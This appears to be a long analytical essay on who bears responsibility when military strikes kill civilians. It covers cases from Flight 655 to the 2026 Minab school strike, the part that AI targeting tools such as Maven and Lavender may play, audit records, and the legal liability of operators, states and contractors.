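Operators sometimes had the right information. The Vincennes's consoles showed the airliner's true altitude, and the gunship's system over Kunduz eventually pointed to the correct building. In 1994 the AWACS was receiving friendly returns. A bad display or a confusing night can reduce an operator's blame for missing such evidence, but the operator still bears some responsibility. The crumple-zone argument applies only where the operator's control was limited, and the extent of that limit has to be established in each case.

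Commanders differ from others involved in a strike because they accept responsibility as part of the job. The captain of a warship answers for what the crew does even while he is asleep. He took the post knowing this, and he has authority over the crew's training, watches and readiness, so it is fair to hold him accountable for some failures he did not personally cause. But accepting responsibility may have no consequences for the commander. General McKenzie took responsibility for the Kabul strike at a press briefing and later advised against punishing anyone.

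The most serious objection to blaming "the system" is that it can leave no one answerable. In *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, the philosophers Talbert and Wolfendale argue that the US military excuses both individuals and itself too easily. Investigators ask what each person knew and intended, but the work is divided among so many people that each can truthfully say they did not know civilians would die. No one is then held responsible, even though the organisation arranged who would know what.

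They reply that ignorance excuses people only if it does not itself come from caring too little. They draw on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes genuine accidents from "systemic" ones, which recur because of an organisation's rules and practices. Crawford points out that civilian deaths rose and fell when US rules of engagement and procedures changed, which would be odd if the deaths were simply bad luck.

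Talbert and Wolfendale propose that planners should take at least as much care to protect foreign civilians as they would accept from an enemy whose operations endangered American civilians. By that standard, they think few, if any, civilian deaths from US drone strikes are honest mistakes.

Other philosophers disagree about individual responsibility. John Doris and Dominic Murphy argue that military training and combat can damage moral judgement so badly that even people who commit atrocities are often not responsible for them. Talbert and Wolfendale answer that responsibility depends on the disregard an action expresses towards its victims, however the person came to feel it. That answer is more persuasive for deliberate cruelty, such as torture, than for an analyst who misreads a video. The analyst may care a great deal about civilians but lack information that someone else had.

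Their argument is therefore much stronger against the institution than against the crew. If commanders keep information from drone pilots, as the two philosophers say, some of the blame shifts from the pilots to the commanders. After Uruzgan, Kabul and many lesser-known strikes with similar errors, it has become hard to believe that incompetence or a shortage of money, rather than indifference, explains the institution's failure to fix a known problem.

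### Which cases fit

Investigators blamed the nearest person too readily in some of the cases, but American investigations usually end with no known penalty for anyone. The cases better support the narrower claim that inquiries, when they do assign personal fault, seldom assign it to the people who designed, bought or maintained the equipment.

| Case | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | Mostly | The Navy blamed the crew and cleared a display it then wanted to change, but the only known penalty was brief |
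| Black Hawks, 1994 | Partly | The board began with headquarters; crews bore most of the career penalties |
| Chinese embassy, 1999 | Partly | The bomber crew escaped blame, but a mid-level officer lost his job over a wider failure |
| Sayd Alim Kalay, 2001 | Partly | The public explanation centres on one controller, with no known penalty |
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | No | Central Command disciplined none of the soldiers |
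| Uruzgan, 2010 | No | Reprimands reached senior officers, and the drone crew's errors were real |
| Hawija, 2015, and Kabul, 2021 | No | Nobody is known to have been punished |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Partly | Penalties reached a general, but not those responsible for the equipment |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Yes | The launcher's commander got 13 years; no penalty is known for leaving the airspace open |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | No | Officers up to a major general were reprimanded |
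| Gettysburg, 2024 | Partly | The captain had real control, but not over software defects across the fleet |
| Pocheon, 2025 | Partly | The pilots skipped checks they controlled, and their commanders also faced charges |

Flight 752 is the clearest example of blaming the nearest person too readily. The operator deserved blame for firing without permission, but Iran's account of the military failure focused on him and not on the people who had put his launcher beside an open airport.

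Nobody can place Minab in the table until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

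## Can an investigation tell what part AI played?

Even a full report on Minab may not show how much Maven contributed. Software can add to an error without malfunctioning, and before investigators start work, engineers may change the program and analysts may correct the data. Investigators can then reconstruct what the software did only if somebody saved the right records. After one strike in Iraq, the US military said it couldn't tell whether AI had been involved.

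### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone killed three American troops in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a missile hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. He had stepped out of his house after hearing noise overhead. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that algorithms from Project Maven had helped identify the night's targets.

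The military admitted in December 2024 that the strikes had probably killed two civilians, and in July 2025 it confirmed the death of one man. An Air Force general had sent al-Rawi's family a two-line condolence letter. Most of Airwars' sources said he did not belong to an armed group, though one listed him among a militia's dead.

For Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, reporters asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that a "comprehensive internal investigation" had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described. According to a longer excerpt of the reply in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*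 (2026), investigators had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the collateral damage estimate.

The two answers, which seemed contradictory to Airwars, can both be true if the investigators' file didn't mention AI and they had no way to find out more. "No indication" would then be weak evidence. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets.

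Finding no sign of AI is strong evidence against its involvement only if investigators were likely to notice it. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that Moore's statement makes it 80% likely that AI helped to find this target. If investigators would notice AI's involvement in only one in ten cases where it had helped, finding none lowers the probability to 78%, but if they would notice it in nine in ten, the probability falls to 29%. Central Command has not said how its investigators looked for AI, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

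Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the answer implied the military was not keeping records of how it assessed targets. She may be right, but the records could also be in a system that the spokesperson's office could not search. Either way, the answer is strange, because the military knew which strike had killed al-Rawi and Moore had been talking about that night's strikes.

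To show that AI caused al-Rawi's death, an investigator has to establish that the military used Maven, that its output changed someone's decision, and that this change led to the death. Central Command addressed only the first point, and even a clear "yes" would not have settled the other two. Maven could have correctly identified a militia's vehicle, and al-Rawi could have died because he walked up to it at the wrong moment.

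### How software can contribute without choosing the target

According to the officials, people had mislabelled the school at Minab years before Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Software can make such an error more dangerous in at least four ways, and each requires different evidence to show.

| What the software does | What investigators need to find out | Records they would need |
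|---|---|---|
| Passes on a stale record | What the entry said that day and who had last checked it | The version of the data in use, with its sources, dates and later edits |
| Ranks the record higher | Whether a lower rank would have delayed or prevented the strike | The model version, its settings and inputs, and the whole ranked list |
| Fails to show a warning | Whether a warning existed and who could see it | A copy of what each person's screen showed |
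| Shortens the review | How long each person looked, and at what | Who opened and clicked what, when, and how many files were waiting |

Ranking is the easiest of these to overlook. Commanders can have Maven rank targets by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A high rank could move a strike from the third week of a war to the first morning, before anyone has rechecked the target's record. Investigators could test for this by rerunning the same version of the program with the record corrected or flagged as old. If the target drops far down the list, the ranking and the bad record together probably brought the strike forward.

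Investigators would have to run the test on the version of Maven that was in use on the day of the Minab strike, because Palantir has changed the program since then and today's version might give a different result. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so investigators would have to run it many times and compare how often the target came out near the top.

The name "Maven" is too broad to identify the software involved in a strike, so an investigator would want to know which model had examined an image and how it had performed on similar terrain. A Pentagon official said in a sworn declaration in June that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had contributed to Maven's work during the Iran war, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, in *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*,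 describes such systems as several algorithms chained together, each passing its flaws to the next. Performance also depends on conditions. In early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow.

It is hard to tell whether an operator was shown a warning without a copy of the screen. A database log may show that the warning existed, but not whether it appeared beside the "approve" button or several menus away. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that the way software presents a recommendation can make people more likely to accept it, even when the decision is entirely theirs.

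Records of clicks and times have limits too. They can show that a file was open for ten minutes, but not whether the reviewer was studying it or talking on the telephone. Investigators would also need a record of what people said to each other, as in Uruzgan.

### What a useful record would contain

Most software keeps logs, usually to help engineers fix faults. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes these logs from an audit record, which must let an outsider reconstruct, perhaps years later, what a system did and on whose authority. Ordinary logs can be incomplete, and people can alter them. When each part of a system keeps its own log, no single record covers the whole decision. The paper proposes one record per decision, to which every part of the system adds what it did.

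*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers of AI agents save each agent's inputs, tool use, outputs, results, and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. It also recommends logs that reveal tampering. The reasoning is probably the least reliable of these records, because a language model's written explanation can leave out what produced its answer. The inputs and rejected plans are better evidence, since investigators can use them to rerun the decision.

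These proposals are mainly for civilian systems, and even there practice lags behind them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a gap between general calls for traceability and the tamper-evident logs an organisation would need to show how it chose and used a model. For military image analysis, *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) calls for transparency in each layer of a system and in how the layers combine, but considers this highly challenging.

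Detailed logs could also make blame less fair. An operator's clicks are the easiest thing to record, while a designer's decision to leave out a warning may survive only in an old contract or meeting minutes. Investigators could end up knowing far more about what the operator did than about what the designer did. Davit Khachatryan suggests building a list of who is responsible for what into each system's logs, so that investigators can trace a fault to its source. The list would help most if it named whoever maintained the data and approved the display.

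Some of the necessary records may already exist. The then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, said in 2025 that the agency had created a standard label for intelligence products generated by AI. If the label stays attached when a product moves into a target file, an investigator could tell that AI had contributed, but not how much anyone relied on it. The Pentagon's inspector general completed its *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* on 10 February 2026, less than three weeks before Minab. The report and its one recommendation, which remains open, are classified.

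Congress has considered making such records compulsory. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, covers AI that supports lethal targeting, including programs that only recommend targets. The military could not use such AI without logs and retained records "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review", but the clause does not specify which records would be sufficient. Just Security found the same vagueness across the Senate's military AI bills, none of which required a review of AI's part after a strike that harmed civilians. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would create a repository of AI failures. The repository might miss a case like Minab, where officers could argue that the software had not failed because it ranked a stale record as its makers intended.

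A good record is also useless if it can't lead to consequences. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls a record without consequences answerability rather than accountability. It also points out that surgeons and pilots sign for their decisions without working more slowly. That comparison is less reassuring for someone who must sign for hundreds of targets a day, because the signature shows only that the person kept up with the workload.

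### What is known about Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious allegations about AI in targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza. In 2024 the magazine +972 published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with a system called Lavender. They said it marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that their units treated its output "as if it were a human decision", according to Common Dreams. They also said the army knew in advance that about 10% of the people marked were not in Hamas's military wing. Airwars reports that Lavender had at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and served only as "a stamp of approval". According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the unnamed officers' accounts, officers mostly checked that the target was a man.

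The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other physical objects. According to the IDF (2024, last updated October 2026), it combines data from separate sources and suggests which objects an analyst should examine for links to armed groups.

The military says it is "completely false" that either tool selects targets on its own. Under its rules, an analyst must examine the sources behind a suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says nobody may treat a person as a target just because he appears in it. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

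The military and the officers partly disagree about facts, because a program that marks people as likely militants makes predictions, unlike a plain database. Someone would have to inspect Lavender to settle that. But the military's denial mostly describes its rules, while the officers described what they did. An army can require an independent examination of every target and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it. The military could do much to answer the allegation by publishing how long analysts spent on each suggestion and how many they rejected. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

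No published Israeli inquiry appears to have examined either system. The military's account does not mention one, although the update came more than two years after the allegations. In a statement to The Guardian, the military promised to investigate "exceptional incidents" thoroughly, but looking into strikes one at a time is a poor way to find a steady error rate. If one person in ten on a list didn't belong there, each wrongful death could look like an isolated mistake. Investigators would have to check a random sample of the list. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that anyone was correcting the model while it was in use.

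If the officers' figures were right and applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly on it, and checking all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would have taken about 206 hours of work.

### How much checking 1,000 targets would take

The first day's 1,000 targets in Iran were reportedly ten times as many as US forces could have processed before Maven, according to Just Security. The table estimates how much human review that number would require. Its assumptions are illustrative:

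- One person reviews each target and spends ten hours a day on reviews.
- Either 2% or 10% of the files contain an error that should rule out the strike. The higher figure is the one alleged for Lavender.
- A reviewer with more time catches more errors, at the rates in the fourth column.

| Time per target | Total hours | Reviewers needed for one day | Errors caught | Bad files left if 2% are wrong | Bad files left if 10% are wrong |
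|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6 | 1 | 5% | 19 | 95 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 4 | 20% | 16 | 80 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 17 | 50% | 10 | 50 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 50 | 80% | 4 | 20 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 200 | 90% | 2 | 10 |

With 2% of the files wrong, lengthening each review from two minutes to half an hour takes 46 more reviewers and stops 12 more bad strikes. Lengthening it to two hours takes another 150 reviewers and stops only two more. The catch rates are guesses, and they would be far too high if every reviewer relied on the same faulty database, as in Belgrade. But whatever the true rates are, a commander who sets the number of targets, the deadline and the size of the staff effectively sets the time for each review, and therefore roughly how many errors get through.

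The military's own figures suggest that reviews are short, though people often misread them. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* describes a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds for a whole team. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The agency's former director has said that a 20-person team using Maven outperformed the 2,000-person cell that worked on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people split 1,000 targets equally and each worked ten hours, they could spend 12 minutes per target.

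Faster software doesn't necessarily make checking worse. If a program assembles a file in a minute instead of three hours, the analyst could spend some of the time saved looking for a school next door. That depends on whether commanders use the time for checking or for more targets. Timestamps would show which they chose, but the Pentagon has not published any for Iran.

### Does asking about AI distract from the decision process?

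In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that the public asked the wrong question after Minab, because the problem was a "deeply flawed decision-making process" whether or not AI was part of it. US forces destroyed the Kunduz hospital and killed a family in Kabul after people misread ambiguous information, and removing AI would not prevent a repeat. She also warns that if AI did contribute at Minab, people will be tempted to blame it, which would take attention away from the officials who had cut the programmes for protecting civilians.

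Others doubt that anyone can separate human error from the software's influence. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that calling the strike a human error may overlook how the software shaped the intelligence and the decisions people based on it. If so, the duty to verify a target should include checking that the software is reliable. In *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), Dorsey argues that relying too much on computer models can displace the judgement commanders need to weigh harm to civilians.

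Crootof is right to place most of the blame on officials, who decide what software to buy, what to check and how fast to work. She also accepts that AI can magnify old errors and add new ones, so she wants more attention to the design of the process. The main distraction is asking whether AI "did it", because the answer is nearly always no. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to CNN. His statement could be true of a strike even if software had ranked an outdated record first and left the reviewer two minutes to read it.

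One of Crootof's own examples shows why investigators still need to know exactly what the machine did. She writes that the Aegis system mislabelled Flight 655 with the icon of a fighter jet, but according to Fogarty's report, an operator attached that label. If the computer had chosen it, the Navy would have needed to correct how Aegis classified aircraft, not just change the display.

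## Who can be held responsible in law?

A military investigation can identify a cause, but it can't convict anyone or award damages. That is left to prosecutors and courts, who apply different tests to the person who fired, the commander, the state and the company that made the software. In theory, the state is the easiest of these to hold responsible, but few courts will hear a case against it.

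### Operators and commanders

The law of war requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. The phrase comes from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The US has not ratified it but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances at the time, so a Patriot crew with one minute is required to do much less than planners with several weeks.

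Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that technology can raise the legal standard when it makes extra precautions practicable. They report that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre says it built a "civilian environment layer" for Maven, and ask why the military was not already using such tools if they work. A commander could fairly reply that the law doesn't oblige him to trust a program nobody has tested in war. That reply is weaker for established tools, such as the software that could compare old and new satellite images of Minab.

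Someone who neglects a feasible precaution may put the state in breach of the law of war without committing a war crime, because a war crime also requires a particular state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. A planner who sincerely believes that a school is a barracks does not intend to attack civilians, even if the belief is careless.

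Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, meaning knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk, is enough to convict. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites a 2008 ICC decision for the rule that crimes of this kind require direct intent. But in 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. The UN mission described recklessness in its finding about Minab, so whether that finding could support a case against a particular officer depends partly on which view prevails.

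The best argument for including recklessness is that, if the law covers only intent, a commander who suspects that his target list is out of date is legally safer if he never finds out which entries are wrong. The argument against it is that every commander knowingly takes risks with civilian lives, so prosecutors could call almost any failed strike reckless afterwards. The requirement that the risk be "unjustified" is meant to prevent this, but judges would have to decide how much risk a military aim justified, and hindsight would affect them as it affects investigators.

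Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, expects AI to push courts towards tests based on risk. If people mostly supervise software, their most likely offence is failing to supervise it, and the main question becomes whether they could have foreseen the harm. She also warns that courts may put too much responsibility on operators, as some have after accidents involving automated aircraft and cars. When she wrote, nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving an AI targeting system.

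Ordinary military law already covers carelessness. The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown led to charges of negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, and the Pocheon bombing led to criminal cases although nobody thought the pilots had meant to hit a town. The absence of criminal charges after the Kunduz and Kabul strikes therefore had more to do with decisions by commanders and investigators than with a lack of available offences.

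Command responsibility makes a commander liable for subordinates' crimes that he knew about, or under the Rome Statute should have known about, and failed to prevent or punish. It fits mistaken strikes poorly because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and there is none if everyone below the commander made an honest error. Software such as Maven cannot be the subordinate either, because it cannot commit crimes or be deterred by punishment. A commander who personally approved a strike can still be held liable for that decision, but prosecutors then have to prove his own state of mind.

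The law is less settled for people less directly involved in a strike. Additional Protocol I also requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, and Bo cites an argument that a reviewer who seriously neglected this duty could be criminally responsible. Causation is a harder problem for programmers, because years and many other people's decisions may come between their code and a death.

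### States

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including acts that break orders. A claimant doesn't have to find a guilty individual or prove which part of the targeting chain failed, and it makes no difference whether a person or a program made the error. But the claimant needs a court with jurisdiction over the state, which usually requires the state's consent.

Iran sued the US over Flight 655 at the International Court of Justice in 1989, relying on two aviation treaties and a 1955 friendship treaty. In a filing there, the US stressed that it had immediately announced its intention to compensate the families. The governments settled in 1996, before the court had ruled. The US agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, an average of about $249,000 per victim, and did not admit legal liability. Iran would have more trouble bringing a case over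 Minab, because the US has left the friendship treaty and the aviation treaties do not cover strikes on schools.

Most families depend on voluntary payments, which US officials can offer without accepting fault. After Kunduz, the military paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. These sums are a small fraction of the Flight 655 settlement. The main difference is that Iran's government pressed the Flight 655 claim in an international court.

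The Department of Justice concluded in 1989 that the State Department could use the Judgment Fund, a permanent fund of public money for court judgments and settlements, to settle with countries whose citizens had died on Flight 655. Payments from the fund are quick, but they don't come out of the military's own budget, so they give commanders little financial reason to change anything.

### The suit against the makers of Aegis

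Relatives of some of the Flight 655 victims also sued in American courts, accusing the Navy of operating the Vincennes negligently and the companies behind Aegis of designing it badly. The defendants listed in *Koohi v. U.S.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit appeals ruling that ended the case, include General Electric, RCA and Computer Sciences Corporation.

The Ninth Circuit first had to decide whether a court could hear such a case. In *Nejad v. United States*, an earlier suit over the same shootdown, a federal court in California had ruled that it could not, reasoning that judges have no standards for deciding how much care a military should take in combat. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, pointing out that American courts had ruled on wartime seizures since the nineteenth century and that awarding damages would not interfere with military operations.

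The families still lost. The government is immune from suit unless it consents, and the Federal Tort Claims Act, the law through which it generally consents, excludes claims arising from "combatant activities" in "time of war". Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the judges held that a deliberate series of significant armed clashes counted as a time of war. Under that exception, it did not matter whether the Navy had acted "carefully or negligently, properly or improperly".

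The companies had no such immunity, but the judges held that federal law displaced (preempted) the claims against them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, the court reasoned that Congress meant US forces to owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they attack in war, and that letting those people sue the weapon's maker would indirectly restore that duty.

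This reasoning is coherent but harsh on the passengers, who were in the missiles' path only because the Navy had mistaken them for an enemy. Because the judges dismissed the case before trial, no court decided whether a system that made operators compare altitude figures from memory was defective, or who had chosen that display, the Navy or the companies.

### What contractors can still argue

The main defence for equipment makers comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. A maker escapes liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of any dangers that the maker knew about and the government did not. The last condition stops companies from hiding a risk to protect a contract.

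Lower courts then went further. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1993), families of Marines killed by a missile from an American aircraft blamed a manufacturing defect. The Central District of California barred the claim, partly because the missile was high-technology equipment with no civilian equivalent. In *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009), a case about abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, the D.C. Circuit announced a general "battle-field preemption" that covered contractors working within military units. The court warned that such suits would often turn into "finger-pointing between the defendant contractor and the military".

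In April 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* that working in a war zone is no longer enough to protect a military contractor from being sued. In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram air base in Afghanistan with a bomb he had built there, badly injuring Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The justices voted six to three to let Hencely sue, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised Fluor's alleged failure to supervise the man. A contractor can still avoid a claim that really challenges the military's own decision.

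Hencely had unusually good evidence because the Army's investigation had concluded that Fluor's complacency and poor supervision were "the primary contributing factor" in the attack. How a military inquiry divides blame can therefore help decide whether anyone has a case in court. If an inquiry examines only the operators, an injured person can't use its findings against the company.

The ruling concerned a services contract and an American soldier, and it did not settle whether foreign victims of a strike can sue a software company. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists the D.C. Circuit's test among those the ruling displaced, but does not mention the Ninth Circuit's. The table applies the rules to some hypothetical faults in targeting software.

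| Fault | Likely result under *Boyle* and *Hencely* |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon specified a screen without warnings, and the vendor built it and disclosed the risk | The vendor is protected |
| The Pentagon specified that screen, but the vendor hid a danger it knew about | The vendor loses the *Boyle* defence |
| The contract did not mention out-of-date records | *Boyle* probably gives no protection |
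| The contract required a check that the vendor left out | The claim may proceed |
| The software showed a warning and a commander ignored it | The claim fails, because the decision was the military's own |

In the middle three cases, a foreign family would still face the Ninth Circuit's rule that nobody owes a duty of care to the target of an attack. The family would also have to prove that the fault caused the death, and would probably need secret records to do so.

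The third row matters most for Maven. If the Pentagon never asked for a check on old records, most people would blame the Pentagon more and Palantir less. But in court the same fact could hurt Palantir, because the *Boyle* defence protects companies only for what the government chose. The Supreme Court also repeated that the defence generally doesn't cover stock products. Companies sell language models like Claude to civilians, so a vendor would find it harder to present one as a weapon built to military order.

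Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, warned that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, demanding sensitive documents and questioning commanders. That would be a real burden in wartime, but it would also reveal who chose a design and who knew about its faults, which military inquiries have rarely published. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expects contractors to rethink their risks and prices. The government has already promised to cover some contractors' liabilities, so taxpayers would pay for those contractors' mistakes.

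### What vendors accept

Palantir denied responsibility for the data behind the Minab strike. Speaking about Maven in general, Louis Mosley, the company's head for the UK and Europe, said in a BBC interview carried by MyJoyOnline that the military must remain responsible for how people use the system's output, and that "there's always a human in the loop". When asked about commanders who might press their officers to approve Maven's suggestions without real checks, he said that was a question for his customers.

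Mosley is right that Palantir does not set the rules of engagement or the number of targets per day, but it influences what an officer sees first and how much effort it takes to find the evidence behind a recommendation. The company also knows more than its users about how the program fails. An officer's final click does not by itself transfer responsibility for those things to the military, though a customer that wrote the specifications would share it.

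Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the Pentagon announced in February that it would phase Claude out. Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey think these "red lines" set a remarkably low bar because they leave out the software that now helps people choose targets. They add that AI companies' safety tests seldom cover international law or how officers behave under time pressure. Their criticism is fair, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also shows why the public can't rely on vendors to restrain a military, since a company that objects can lose the customer.

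### Does AI create a responsibility gap?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. People normally deserve blame for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behavior. The maker and user of a learning machine may both be unable to do so, and blaming either would then be unfair.

In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the idea to a weapon that chooses its own targets and bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned that it could choose badly, and the commander did not pick the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, since fighting justly requires someone who can answer for the deaths.

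One reply is that a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon can be held responsible for that choice, just as for firing inaccurate artillery near a town. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the commander if the machine really makes its own decisions. The reply seems right when the commander knows roughly how often the weapon errs, but much weaker when nobody has measured its error rate.

None of the strikes compared here clearly involved the kind of responsibility gap Matthias describes. Engineers chose the criteria that caused a Tornado to be classified as a missile, and officials said people had mislabelled the school at Minab. These errors were foreseeable, and investigators could in principle have traced them to someone. Matthias's argument better fits a learned model, such as an image classifier that fails in snow for reasons its makers can't explain, although someone would still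 have decided to use it in winter.

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller objects for a different reason. According to Bo, he argues that human warfare already has an accountability gap. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller thinks a gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one, and he expects it to be smaller because he thinks machines will misidentify fewer targets.

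Bo answers that nobody should treat the existing gap as inevitable, because it results partly from laws written to punish intended harm and partly from governments' unwillingness to pursue unintended harm. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because militaries publish no reliable error rates for people and because human and machine errors now contribute to each other. For example, an analyst mislabels a building, a program ranks it highly, and a tired officer trusts the ranking.

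"Larger" could also refer to either the share of mistaken strikes that nobody answers for or their number. Suppose people carry out 100 mistaken strikes in a war and someone answers for ten of them. With AI, the same number of attacks produces 50 mistaken strikes, and someone answers for one. The share that nobody answers for rises from 90% to 98%, but the number falls from 90 to 49. If AI also lets the force attack ten times as many targets, and the error rate and the 98% share stay the same, the number rises to 490.

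Heller's comparison is the right one for deciding whether to use a machine in a given attack, because having a human to blame does not help a civilian who has been killed. But it depends on the number of attacks staying the same, and the first day in Iran suggests that it does not. Bo has the better case on what governments should do, because the US files from Iraq and Syria show almost no penalties, and that record is a weak standard for judging anything new.

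### The rules in late 2026

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Because the directive governs weapons, it largely excludes programs that recommend targets to officers who then order a missile launch, although such programs may shape the decision just as much.

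The civilian-harm rules of 2023 apply to such strikes, but most of the staff who implemented the rules are gone. Shoker and Dorsey report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers during the war with Iran. Those lawyers advise commanders on precautions before an attack, so a smaller or more cautious legal corps would weaken another check on strikes.

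In Congress, Senator Gillibrand's bill would at least cover software that only recommends targets. Representative Sara Jacobs has called for strict guardrails and a guarantee that a human takes part in every decision to use lethal force. That guarantee would probably not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, since by every published account people approved it. After *Hencely*, Congress could pass a law shielding contractors from liability or exposing them to more of it, or it could leave the matter to the courts.

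International talks produced even less. The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian, more than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate it within a year. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. After an all-night session that ended on 21 November, the conference only asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

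Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) describes the same outcome. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to the US as well as Russia. A treaty limited to fully autonomous weapons would in any case have largely excluded decision-support systems. Bo cites research that found the two kinds of system work similarly until the moment of attack, since both match sensor data against stored descriptions of targets.

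### What three reforms would have changed

Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts" would make states pay for serious harm to civilians in war without anyone proving that an attack was unlawful or careless. Relatives of the Flight 655 victims would have needed to show only that a US missile had killed their family members, which the US admitted the same day. They would not have had to argue about the role of Aegis or wait eight years for a settlement.

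The rule could also give a military a reason to check its targets. At the average compensation paid per death for Flight 655, the 156 deaths at Minab would cost about $39 million. Reviewing each of the first day's targets for another half-hour would take 500 hours and cost $100,000 at a generous $200 an hour. The review would pay for itself if it had better than a one-in-390 chance of preventing one such strike. The military would have this incentive only if the compensation came out of its own budget and not the Judgment Fund. Compensation would also leave open who had made the error, and states that often go to war have an obvious reason to refuse the rule.

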